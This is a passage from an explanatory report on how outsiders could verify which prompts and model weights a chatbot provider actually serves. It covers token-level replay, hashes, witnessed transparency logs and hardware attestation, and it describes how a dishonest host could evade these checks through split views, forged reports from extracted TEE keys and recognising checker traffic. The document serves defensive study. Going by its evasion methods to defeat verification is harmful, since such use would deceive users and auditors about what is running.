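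Karvonen and colleagues developed a version called Token-DiFR that also works when the provider samples tokens at random. The randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that determines a whole sequence of random-looking numbers. If the checker knows the provider's seed and sampling method, they can reproduce the same randomness:

1. The checker gives the trusted copy the prompt and the provider's reply, and obtains logits for every position in one pass.
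2. They use the shared seed to generate the random number that the provider should have added to each token's logit.
3. They find the token with the highest total and compare its total with that of the token the provider returned.

The score for a position is the gap between the two:

gap = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p])

Here v is the checker's token, p is the provider's token, ℓ is the logit, g is the random number, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the randomness matters. If the tokens are the same, the gap is zero. Suppose the checker's totals are 8.31 for "wet", 8.30 for "rainy" and 5.10 for "sunny". If the provider returned "rainy", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 3.21 for "sunny" would be suspicious.

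In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly matched the checker's. This helps explain why comparing whole replies fails. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, a 200-token reply would match in full less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). Replay avoids this problem because the checker generates each token from the provider's earlier tokens, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

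Token-DiFR distinguished models compressed to 4 bits per weight from the originals almost perfectly, using only 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when only the model's stored calculations had been compressed to 8 bits. When honest providers could be using different types of GPU, the standard method had trouble detecting an increase in one Qwen model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

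These results are much better than those of the statistical tests, some of which could barely detect 8-bit compression of the weights. Replay also takes little compute, because a model can process a finished reply several times faster than it can write one. The researchers suggest checking a random sample of replies, which should reveal any fault that affects the service consistently.

Outsiders can already use replay on open-weight models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. But a dishonest provider could use the genuine model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Outsiders can check ordinary traffic only if the provider shares its seeds and sampling method.

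Replay should also offer some evidence about the prompt. The trusted copy has to receive the same input as the provider's model, so if a host secretly added instructions, a replay without them would probably show larger gaps. The researchers' main experiments changed the compression, temperature, seed and sampling code rather than the prompt, so it isn't clear how small an addition replay could detect.

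For closed models, outsiders can't run a replay because they have no copy of the weights. The provider can run one on its own traffic, which could catch faults like those that affected Claude in 2025. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An outside auditor with access to the weights could do the same, but the public would then have to rely on the auditor's report.

### What Replicate's hashes prove

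The hosting company Replicate names model versions by their hashes and keeps older versions available. *Silent Updates* calls this system the strongest link between a name and a fixed version at any company it examined. It adds that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-identical to the tested one.

A matching hash doesn't prove that a model is unchanged if the evaluator can't inspect the file. Suppose a researcher tests a model on Replicate in March, records its hash and sees the same hash in September. If Replicate is honest and its system works as intended, the version hasn't changed. But Replicate both calculates and displays the hash. A dishonest host could show the old hash while running new weights, and the researcher would see no difference in the hash.

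An honest host can't change a version's contents without changing its hash. Replicate's system therefore protects well against confusion and undisclosed routine updates but only weakly against deception.

If the file is public, an outsider can compute its hash and confirm that the host has named the right file. But a server can load the right file and still run something different. Karvonen and colleagues made their 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B by changing a start-up option in vLLM, so the file on disk and its hash could have stayed the same while the model in memory changed. Replicate doesn't disclose the precision at which it runs each model, so a user can't tell from the version's hash whether this has happened.

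Even a perfect match only identifies a file; it does not show that a server is running it. Debian users can check the file they run by hashing it, because they install it on their own computers. A chatbot's users never receive the file, so they have only the company's word for what its servers loaded.

### Cases A, B and C

Hashing the published prompt doesn't reveal the insider's edit in Case A. The company could guard against such edits by making its servers reject any prompt whose hash differs from the approved one. At xAI, this check could have stopped an employee from single-handedly changing Grok's instructions, provided that employee couldn't also approve a new hash or switch off the check.

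Hashing the template also doesn't help in Case B, where the inserted text changes. Public source code for the software that fills in the template would show what kinds of text it can add, but not what it added to a particular conversation or what a retrieved help page contained. If the weights are open, a replay using the expected rendered prompt might reveal the difference.

How well outsiders can detect case C, a change of weights under the same model name, depends on whether the weights are public. If they are, replay is the best check available to an outsider, and a deceptive host could pass it reliably only by recognising the checker's requests. If they aren't, a hash from the provider would reveal a change the provider wasn't trying to hide, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini snapshot in June 2025, but a provider that wanted to conceal a change could keep displaying the old hash.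 To rule this out, outsiders would need something the provider doesn't control to report what the server had loaded, which is the purpose of hardware attestation.

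## What would a public log of prompts and model versions prove?

A provider that displays a hash on its own website can replace the hash at any time, and an outsider who didn't save a copy can't prove what the original was. A transparency log prevents this because it is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. Web browsers and programming tools already rely on such logs, and a chatbot's provider could use one to record every version of its system prompt and model.

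### How a log exposes a changed entry

Suppose a log's operator builds a Merkle tree from eight entries, each describing one version of a system prompt. The operator hashes each entry to get H1 to H8, then joins H1 to H2 and hashes the result to get H12. It does the same with the other pairs, then pairs and hashes the new hashes in the same way until only one, the root, is left.

```
                      root
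              /                  \
          H1-4                    H5-8
         /    \                  /    \
      H12      H34            H56      H78
      / \      / \            / \      / \
    H1   H2  H3   H4        H5   H6  H7   H8
```

If someone changes a comma in entry 3, H3 changes, and so do H34, H1-4 and the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) also specifies that the operator puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

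An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To check entry 3, a reader needs its text and three hashes from the operator: H4, H12 and H5-8.

1. The reader hashes the text to get H3.
2. They combine H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. They combine H12 with H34 to get H1-4.
4. They combine H1-4 with H5-8 and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, the log contains exactly that text. The reader doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

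A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H1-4 and H56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends H1-4, H56 and H78. The reader combines H1-4 with H56 and gets the old root, then combines H56 with H78 to get H5-8, and H1-4 with H5-8 to get the new root. Since the same hashes for the first six entries produce both roots, nobody has altered, deleted or reordered those entries.

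Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes because 2³ = 8, and a log of a million needs 20 because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A consistency proof for a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

### Split views, monitors and witnesses

All these checks can succeed even if the operator shows different logs to different people, which is called a split view. A provider could show journalists a log in which its March prompt has a rule against flattery, and show everyone else a log in which the prompt lacks that rule. Each proof would be valid within its own tree. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view defeats the checks in their specification, so anyone who relies on those checks alone still has to trust the operator.

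Witnesses make a split view much harder. A witness is an independent party that signs a new checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with the last one the witness signed. A witness needs to store only that last checkpoint, so it takes few resources to run. Users' software rejects any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda describes a small example he built, a directory of encryption keys whose log needs signatures from two of three witnesses. Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own company run the witnesses. Any two pairs of witnesses share a member, so the operator could get two conflicting logs signed only if at least one witness signed both. Requiring three of ten would be weaker, because the operator could show one log to three witnesses and a different log to another three. Valsorda's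 remedy is to give signatures from at least eight of the ten to the people who check the log, since any group of three must include one of those eight. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures, pointed out that if users and checkers trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show them entirely different logs without anyone noticing.

A witness doesn't read the entries, so a monitor downloads them all and looks for ones that shouldn't be there. This check is needed because, as Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* says, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." A monitor can't rely on the operator's search page, because an ordinary log can't prove that a search returned every match.

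Few witnesses are ready for heavy use. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 custodians around the world run dedicated devices, but one Google team is responsible for all of them. That team was still preparing its production witness in 2026, and the operator IPng listed its own witness as under construction. A provider could start a prompt log with the existing witnesses, but would have few independent organisations to choose from.

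### Certificates and the DigiNotar breach

Transparency logs became widespread because of a failure in web security. A browser uses a website's certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority, to confirm that it has reached the real site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Most browsers had no reason to reject the false certificates because they trusted DigiNotar.

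Engineers at Google responded by developing Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and owners of web addresses can check the logs for certificates they didn't request. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Thawte, a Symantec brand, had issued it.

The logs are much less useful when nobody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring missed them, and the company learned of them from outsiders in September 2025.

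A dishonest authority could also leave a false certificate out of the logs. Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted browsers to eventually reject unlogged certificates, as Chrome and Safari have done since 2018. An attacker who wants these browsers to accept a false certificate now has to use a logged one, which the victim can find.

### Logs for software and AI models

Google runs a similar log, the checksum database, for packages in the programming language Go. Each entry contains a package's name, version and hash. When a programmer downloads a package, the Go software checks an inclusion proof before accepting it. An attacker swapping in a malicious copy of version 1.4 would have to log a second hash for that version, which anyone reading the log could spot.

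Sigstore, a free service for signing software, has a log called Rekor that records who signed what. Only the owner of an identity can tell whether a signature made under it is genuine, so owners need to watch the log for entries they didn't make. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the company's work on a tool that automatically watches for these entries.

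Some users could not monitor Rekor. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that the original log grew about 50 times faster than it could be searched for one project's entries. In late 2025, Sigstore released a redesigned version that a single program can read fast enough to keep up with. Sigstore had intended to make the new version the default, but decided in 2026 to keep the original as the default "for the foreseeable future", partly to avoid disrupting users twice.

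The software that checks a log can also have flaws. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a now-fixed flaw in a Sigstore library that affected programs requiring entries in several logs. The library could count several entries from the same log towards that requirement, so an attacker who controlled one log could meet it.

AI developers have started signing models with the same tools. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. That April, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library, which it said would let users verify that an application is using exactly the model its developers created. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs each model during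 upload and records the signing in Sigstore's log.

A signature protects users only if the software that loads the model checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing this check on servers that download models is still manual.

Many people also run a compressed copy that someone other than the developer made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such copies on the site Hugging Face. None recorded the full software environment its maker had used, so nobody could recreate the copy from the signed original by following the record. Once Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings, they exactly recreated seven of eight files from four collections, so better disclosure would solve much of this problem. Until someone recreates a compressed copy from the original, a signature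 on it shows who released it but not that it is a faithful copy of the developer's model.

A closed provider controls the whole process, so it could avoid this gap by logging the hash of the compressed file its servers load.

### What a prompt log would contain

No major chatbot provider runs a log like this for its prompts, but the existing logs suggest a workable design. The provider would add an entry for each new version of the prompt, model or related settings, rather than for each conversation, so the log would stay small enough for anyone to download.

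| Part of the entry | What the provider would record |
|---|---|
| Template | The exact text, including spaces and line breaks |
| Tool text | Every tool description, and every reminder the server may add |
| Variable rules | Each variable's name, the kind of value it can have and its maximum length |
| Model snapshot | Its name, the hash of the weights and the numerical precision |
| Start time and scope | When the version goes live, in which product and for what share of users |

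The log has to record the exact text of each prompt because small changes in formatting can alter a model's replies. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which capital letters, blank spaces and bullet points affected performance. An entry that recorded only "minor formatting changes" would omit details that might matter.

Others have proposed parts of this design. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* puts signed tool descriptions in a Merkle tree. Mushkani proposes a public repository for government prompts that would record who wrote each one and why it changed, and link each output to the exact prompt version used to produce it. Readers would learn more about why a prompt changed than they would from a table of hashes, but they would have to trust the repository's managers not to rewrite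 its history.

The values of a prompt's variables change too often to log, so the log needs a rule for what each variable can contain. The rule for the current time could require a valid date and time within a minute of the real one. If the server enforced this rule, nobody could use that variable to insert hidden instructions, as Recombine did with Grok's template. A user's name and location are private, so the provider could log the rules for them publicly and show the values only to that user.

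Retrieved text is harder to log than prompts and model versions. A company could log every version of its own help pages, including any notes for the chatbot, and such a log would have recorded WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend a regulator. But the company can't log web search results in advance, so the user would need a copy of whatever the server retrieved for their question.

Companies often run A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The log would need an entry for each version before the test began, including the share of users who would receive it. Otherwise a provider could log only its main prompt and leave out the others by calling them experiments. Even a test on 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have reached five million people.

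### Secret and deleted text

A provider may have good reasons to keep some instructions secret, such as rules for detecting abuse. It can log a hash of the secret text and later show the text to an auditor or a court, who can check it against the hash. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) uses this method for research records, which contain hashes of prompts and responses while the text stays private.

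An ordinary hash doesn't hide text that is easy to guess. If an outsider suspects that an instruction is one of 10,000 likely sentences, they can hash all 10,000 and look for a match. Valsorda had this problem with email addresses and solved it with a hash that only the directory's operator can compute. A prompt log could use a simpler method, in which the provider attaches a long random number to the text before hashing it and reveals the number only to people allowed to read the text.

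Secrecy also makes it easy for a company to look transparent while telling the public almost nothing about its prompts, since it could log only hashes. Publishing the length and purpose of each hidden passage would help. Mushkani similarly suggests publishing information about each sensitive prompt while restricting access to its text.

A log's permanence is also a problem because a court might order a provider to remove personal information from an old prompt, and removing an entry would break the log. Valsorda avoids this by storing only hashes in the log and keeping the original keys in an ordinary database. A provider could likewise delete a prompt's text and leave its hash in the log. But Valsorda points out that nobody can then tell whether an operator has lost the original or is refusing to show it.

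### Comparison with a GitHub repository

GitHub stores files with a system called Git, in which each saved version includes the hash of the one before it. Anyone with a copy of the history will therefore notice if the owner rewrites it. Someone without a copy may not notice, because the owner can replace the public history. The owner can also choose the date attached to each version.

Unlike Willison's collection of Anthropic's prompts, a witnessed log doesn't depend on one volunteer. Several organisations check and sign every checkpoint, even if they have no interest in system prompts. Their signatures can include the time, which makes backdating obvious. If an entry has a start time of 1 March but first appears in a checkpoint from 9 March, anyone can see that the provider logged it eight days late.

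GitHub is much easier to read than the log, since it highlights the changes between versions. A provider could publish the text there and put only its hash in the log.

A log that someone has to remember to update would have the same problem as xAI's repository. The provider would need to make logging part of deployment, with servers that load a prompt only if it comes with a valid inclusion proof. This needn't delay an urgent fix, such as OpenAI's late-night edit to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy. Rekor's new version takes a few seconds to return a proof, and the witnesses for Valsorda's directory add less than a second. His whole log took under 500 lines of code, though connecting one to a large company's servers would be much more work.

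### Who can check that an entry is true?

An entry in a prompt log would claim that the company's servers started using a certain prompt and model at a certain time. Readers could confirm that the text matched its hash and that no version had two different texts, but they couldn't confirm that the servers used it. The company could log one prompt and run another, and the log's proofs would all still be valid. Certificate and Go package logs make claims that outsiders can check, because a domain owner knows which certificates it ordered and anyone can see whether a package has two hashes.

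A public log proves what the provider stated and when, which can be valuable in a dispute. If xAI had kept one, Asato's lawyers could have shown which prompt the company said was live on 12 January, instead of relying on files last changed weeks earlier.

A user would also need to know which log entry applied to a particular reply. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt" that records the model version, tools and any fallback used for each answer. Schmalbach reviewed the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs in April 2026 and found that none offered a complete, portable receipt, though several provided parts of one. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service names the model its router chose.

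A provider could add the log entry's number to such a receipt and sign it. The user would then have a statement about their own conversation that the provider couldn't later deny making, though the signature wouldn't prove that the statement was true.

Certificate Transparency gives stronger protection because browsers receive the certificate itself and can refuse it if it isn't logged. A chatbot's app never receives the system prompt. It could refuse to connect unless the server sent the hash of a logged prompt, but a dishonest operator could send that hash while using a different prompt. The operator could also go back to an old prompt, because an inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest one. Refusing unlogged versions works only if the app has a trustworthy report of what the server loaded, which is why Apple combines its log with attestation from its servers' hardware.

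### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, an insider who edits the live prompt leaves no trace in a log that is separate from deployment. If the servers load only logged prompts, and the insider can't switch off that check, the insider has to create a public entry for the edit. That entry can trigger an alert to the company, and nobody can quietly delete it. With that check in place, xAI could have learned of the May 2025 edit before users saw the results, and outsiders could have read the exact wording.

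In Case B, where the inserted text changes, an entry for the template alone would stay the same. If the log also covered tool descriptions and variable rules, an honest provider would have to add an entry whenever it changed them. The log still wouldn't show a changed value that fit the rules, such as the date that interfered with the developer's test of GPT-5 mini. The user would have to see the value the server inserted to catch that.

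In Case C, a log improves on a hash on the provider's website because it gives each change of weights that the provider reports a permanent public date. A dishonest provider could still change the weights and leave the old entry as the latest one. The log would then contain a false statement that the provider couldn't withdraw, but showing that it was false would take evidence from the servers.

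## Can hardware prove what a server is running?

Only evidence from the servers can expose a company that logs one prompt and runs another. Some processors can produce such evidence. They contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can sign an attestation, a statement giving the hash of the software loaded into that area.

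Chip makers sell trusted execution environments (TEEs) for servers largely to customers who rent computers from a cloud company and want to keep their data private from it. Checking what a chatbot's server is running is harder, because the company being checked operates the server and may own it.

### How remote attestation works

Suppose a chatbot app checks the server before it sends the user's question:

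1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software as it loads into the TEE. This hash is the measurement.
2. The app connects and sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the random number in a report, and signs the report with a secret key that belongs to that particular chip.
4. The app checks the signature. It uses certificates from the manufacturer, which confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
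5. The app checks that the report contains the number it sent, and compares the measurement with an expected value.

The random number stops the provider from saving a good report in March and replaying it after changing the software. The signature stops the provider from forging a report, as long as the key stays secret.

If the server software is open source and its build is reproducible, anyone can compute the expected digest. If the software is secret, users have to get the digest from its developer. They can then confirm only that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura (2026) puts it in *Attestable Audit*.

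Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor's first measurement covers only what the virtual machine contains when it starts. After that, a Linux feature can hash files as the virtual machine opens them and add each hash to a special register. Software can extend this register but can't overwrite it:

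new value = hash(old value, hash of the file)

On Intel's chips, the signed report includes the register's latest value. The app requests the list of files from the server, repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the register's value. If the operator left a file off the list, the values would not match.

### Tying the report to the connection

A genuine report doesn't show that the attested machine wrote the reply. A provider could keep one machine running the software it claims to use, produce reports from that machine, and send users' questions to another. Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to verifying models with TEEs in *Trust, but Verify*.

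The usual solution is to put the connection's encryption key in the report. In a design that Cai and colleagues describe, the program in the TEE creates a key pair, and the private key never leaves the TEE. The program can put a hash of the public key in a part of the report that software fills in. The app then accepts only a connection that uses this key, so another machine could copy the report but couldn't complete the connection without the private key. This answers most of the objection, provided that the code in the TEE passes the question to the attested model.

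A report that contains only the random number is much weaker, because an attacker could forward the app's number to a genuine machine and present the resulting report as their own. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that when the report also covers something like the server's certificate, this relay works only if a private key leaks.

The app has to run the check every time it connects. A provider that wrote the app could release a version that skips the check, or change a website's code between visits. Users therefore need an app that outsiders can inspect, or a separate program that does the checking.

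### Adding the GPU

Large language models run on GPUs, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode that works with TDX or SEV-SNP. Before sending any data to the GPU, the virtual machine requests and checks a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings. The hardware then encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU and, on the newer Blackwell systems, between GPUs. A user's app can check both the processor's report and the GPU's.

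The GPU's report identifies the hardware and its configuration, but not the model. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before any of it reaches the GPU, and fully controls the GPU's configuration. Software in the virtual machine therefore determines which weights and prompt the GPU receives, so anyone who wants to identify them has to examine the virtual machine.

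### How the weights and prompt enter the report

In Cai and colleagues' design, the processor first measures the core of the operating system and its start-up command. A small program included in that measurement then checks the disk, which holds the rest of the operating system and the software that runs the model. These checks could also cover the software's settings, including any start-up option that compresses the model in memory.

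The server program hashes the weights when it loads them and adds the result to the report. Users can trust this hash only if they trust the program, because a program could be written to hash one file and load another. The processor would measure that program correctly, but someone would have to read its code to discover the substitution.

Cai and colleagues suggest treating a closed model's name as a label for one file of weights, which can stay secret, and checking that the name always comes with the same hash. A user could then confirm that the model is the same one as last month, or the one whose hash appears in a safety report.

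Whether the measurement covers the prompt depends on where the server gets it:

| Source of the text | Covered at start-up? | What the server's code could do |
|---|---|---|
| Template stored on the checked disk | Yes | Nothing more |
| Template downloaded after start-up | No | Hash every download and add it to the report |
| Date, user's name and other inserted values | No | Attest the rendered prompt |
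| Web pages and help articles | No | Attest the rendered prompt and show the user the retrieved text |

A provider that wants to edit a prompt without restarting all its servers has a good reason to have them download it. Editing the prompt then doesn't change the server program or its measurement. Imamura describes the same problem with software libraries that a program loads while it is running, which can change without changing the measured program.

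The server's code can close this gap by assembling the rendered prompt inside the TEE, hashing it together with the reply and the weights' hash, and signing the result with a key whose public half is in the attestation report. The processor wouldn't need to produce a new report for every message, because the same key could sign many replies. Checking the signature would also show whether a filter outside the TEE had altered a reply.

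A hash of the rendered prompt is useful only to someone who has the text. If the provider wants to keep part of the text secret, the code could sign a narrower statement, for example that the prompt consisted of a particular template from the public log plus the date and the user's name. The user would then rely on whoever had read the code to confirm that it signs such statements only when they are true.

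### Linking test results to the served model

Attestation could show that a safety test used the same weights that users are getting, though it doesn't directly show how the model behaves. In Imamura's proposal, a program in a TEE tests a model and produces a signed certificate containing the weights' hash, the test's settings and the score. A user compares that hash with the one in the server's report. This would link safety results to running models, which *Silent Updates* could not find a way to do at any of nine AI companies.

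The company could still run many tests and publish only the good results, so Imamura recommends that users decide in advance which tests they require. The score also might not hold under a different system prompt. The idea is at an early stage for language models, since Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner on Python code rather than testing a model.

### The cost in speed

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without the protections. With them on, the server produced 15.4% fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time and 2.9% fewer when handling 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service works. In the 64-request test, the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

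Newer measurements cover much larger models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and unprotected runs on one machine with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs.

| Model | GPUs | Conditions | Output speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 2,048-token replies | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2,048-token replies | About 3% |
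| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 256-token replies | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | 4,000-token inputs | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | 32,000-token inputs | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard software, without fixes | 34–39% |

The large loss in the last row comes mostly from software. With the protections on, each command that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test of a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without the protections. The software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. It also needs a fix that lets the GPU keep working while it sends tokens back to the processor. With both changes, the loss for a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU was usually under 1%.

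Software can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. For MiniMax-M2.7, most of this overhead arises while the model reads its input, so it matters less when the reply is long. A chatbot that gives short answers could therefore have more overhead than the headline 3%.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that the technology is fast. They published the bad results along with the good ones, and they changed only the protections between paired runs. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protections are secure. Yuan and colleagues argued in April 2025 that TEEs were too slow for large-scale AI, citing a slowdown of up to twofold on ordinary processors. The GPU results have made that argument largely out of date, although a slowdown of a few percent would still cost a leading company a lot of money.

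### What physical access can do

Attestation fails if someone extracts the key that signs the reports, because they can then sign a report with any measurement they like. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract the key cheaply.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from Intel servers whose security status was fully up to date. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. With the keys, they could produce valid reports for unprotected software. They also passed off a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, and got a language model application running outside any TEE to pass attestation. A related attack on AMD's newest protections extracted secret keys from a program in a protected virtual machine.

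A chatbot provider with an extracted key could show every user an attestation report for the published prompt and weights while running something else, which is the kind of cheating attestation is supposed to prevent. Users who compared their reports might notice that a single chip seemed to be serving everyone, but the provider could avoid this by extracting more keys.

Intel maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Schneier counters in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

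*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out months before TEE.fail that Intel and AMD exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, so users have to trust the place where the machine is kept. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large generative models, also assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically or swaps the GPU. This assumption may be reasonable for someone renting a server from a large cloud company. It is much less reasonable for someone checking an AI company that owns its servers, because the most likely attacker is the company itself.

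Some attacks don't need physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's report on a USENIX Security 2026 paper, a flaw called Fabricked let a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. When a manufacturer can fix a flaw with an update, it can withdraw its approval of older versions, and apps will then reject servers that haven't installed the fix. Another attack, TDXRay, let a malicious host infer sensitive data from Intel's protected virtual machines. It mainly threatens users' privacy, and Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends defences in the software inside the TEE.

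Even a cheap physical attack would be risky for a company that wanted to deceive its own customers. Someone would have to get the equipment, attach it to a live server and retrieve the key, and colleagues might notice. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis on the research forum ethresear.ch, argues that this would be hard to do in a large data centre without leaving traces or prompting a whistleblower. The company also couldn't pass the attack off as an oversight, as it could with an out-of-date web page. Attestation therefore still makes deception considerably harder, though not impossible.

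### Proving who controls the machine

Several proposed remedies add a second signature from whoever runs the data centre. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version, in which the owner or cloud company signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The app then checks that the machine's identity number in this statement matches the one in the attestation evidence. Intel has released the first version of a tool that extracts these numbers. The statements last five years by default, which is a long time if the owner sells the machine, and Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods.

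AMD already lets registered cloud companies use a signing key that identifies them. Sakurai's TEE Anchor would let any organisation vouch for its machines, whether they use Intel, AMD or Arm chips. It would add about five milliseconds to the check on Intel's chips. *Mind the Gap* describes another design, which combines evidence from the chip manufacturer and the data-centre operator.

These signatures protect against a stranger who claims that a hacked server in their home is in a secure data centre. They are less useful when an AI company owns the data centre, because they would correctly confirm that the machine belongs to the company under suspicion.

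The signatures would help more if the company rented its servers from someone with no reason to join in the deception. Imamura recommends a neutral host for a similar reason. But the large cloud companies aren't always neutral. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to independent checking. Its members verify where machines are, sometimes in person, and keep a joint public register. This is expensive, as Sakurai points out, and a visit shows only that nobody had tampered with the machine by that day.

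The ethresear.ch analysis concluded that customers of all three big clouds still had to trust the operator. A TDX report from Google's cloud showed that the hardware was genuine, but not that it was in a Google data centre. Microsoft's evidence identified its cloud, but users couldn't confirm that an important layer of Microsoft's software matched the published source. Amazon's Nitro system had the simplest report to check, but the report relied on Amazon's own signature, and Nitro didn't encrypt memory in the way that Intel's and AMD's TEEs do. The analysis was written by a developer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

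### What attestation would reveal in the three cases

Attestation is most useful in Case A, where an insider edits the live prompt. If the measurement covers the template, or the server's code hashes each template it downloads, the edit changes a value that the app checks. An app that accepted only publicly logged templates would refuse to connect until someone logged the edited template. An employee who can edit a prompt is also unlikely to have the access and skill to extract a key from a processor.

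In Case B, the inserted text changes, but the template stays the same and so would an ordinary attestation report. If the server's code signed the rendered prompt and the user could see the inserted text, the user could discover a changed date or tool description. They could also have seen WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend a regulator, if the server had retrieved it for their question. None of this requires new hardware, but the provider would have to write the code and be willing to show users the text.

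For a closed model in Case C, attestation can show users that the provider has changed the weights, which outside testing can't. Changing the weights changes their hash, and users can notice this without having a copy of the model. If ChatGPT had been attested in April 2025, users would have seen that the weights behind GPT-4o were new.

These results depend on the chip's manufacturer as well as on the security of its hardware. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it, so a dishonest manufacturer could help forge reports. An AI provider would normally need another company's help to do this, but not if it makes its own chips. Apple does, which is why Trail of Bits' *PCC* warned in 2024 that attestation would give Apple's users only limited guarantees. Cryptographic proofs of a model's calculations don't rely on the chip, but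 they take far more computing power.

Users also depend on people who read the measured code. Suppose the server program adds an instruction to the prompt whenever a question mentions a lawsuit. The processor will measure that program accurately, every signature will be valid, and the hash will match the expected value, because someone computed that value from the same program. A careful reader can find the instruction if the source is public. If the source is secret, Imamura's method could run automated checks on it inside a TEE and publish the results, but those checks would find the instruction only if someone had designed them to look for that kind of behaviour.

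## What do AI services that already use attestation and logs prove?

Since 2024, Apple has combined attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Google and WhatsApp now run similar services. These companies wanted to show that nobody, including their own staff, can read users' data. This required them to prove a good deal about the software on their servers, but they have proved much less about the instructions their models receive.

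### How an iPhone checks a PCC server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design, describes a check that takes place before any server can read the user's request:

1. The device builds a request containing the prompt, the choice of model and the model's settings.
2. Apple's load balancer suggests a small group of servers.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the attested software in the public log.
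4. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can decrypt it.

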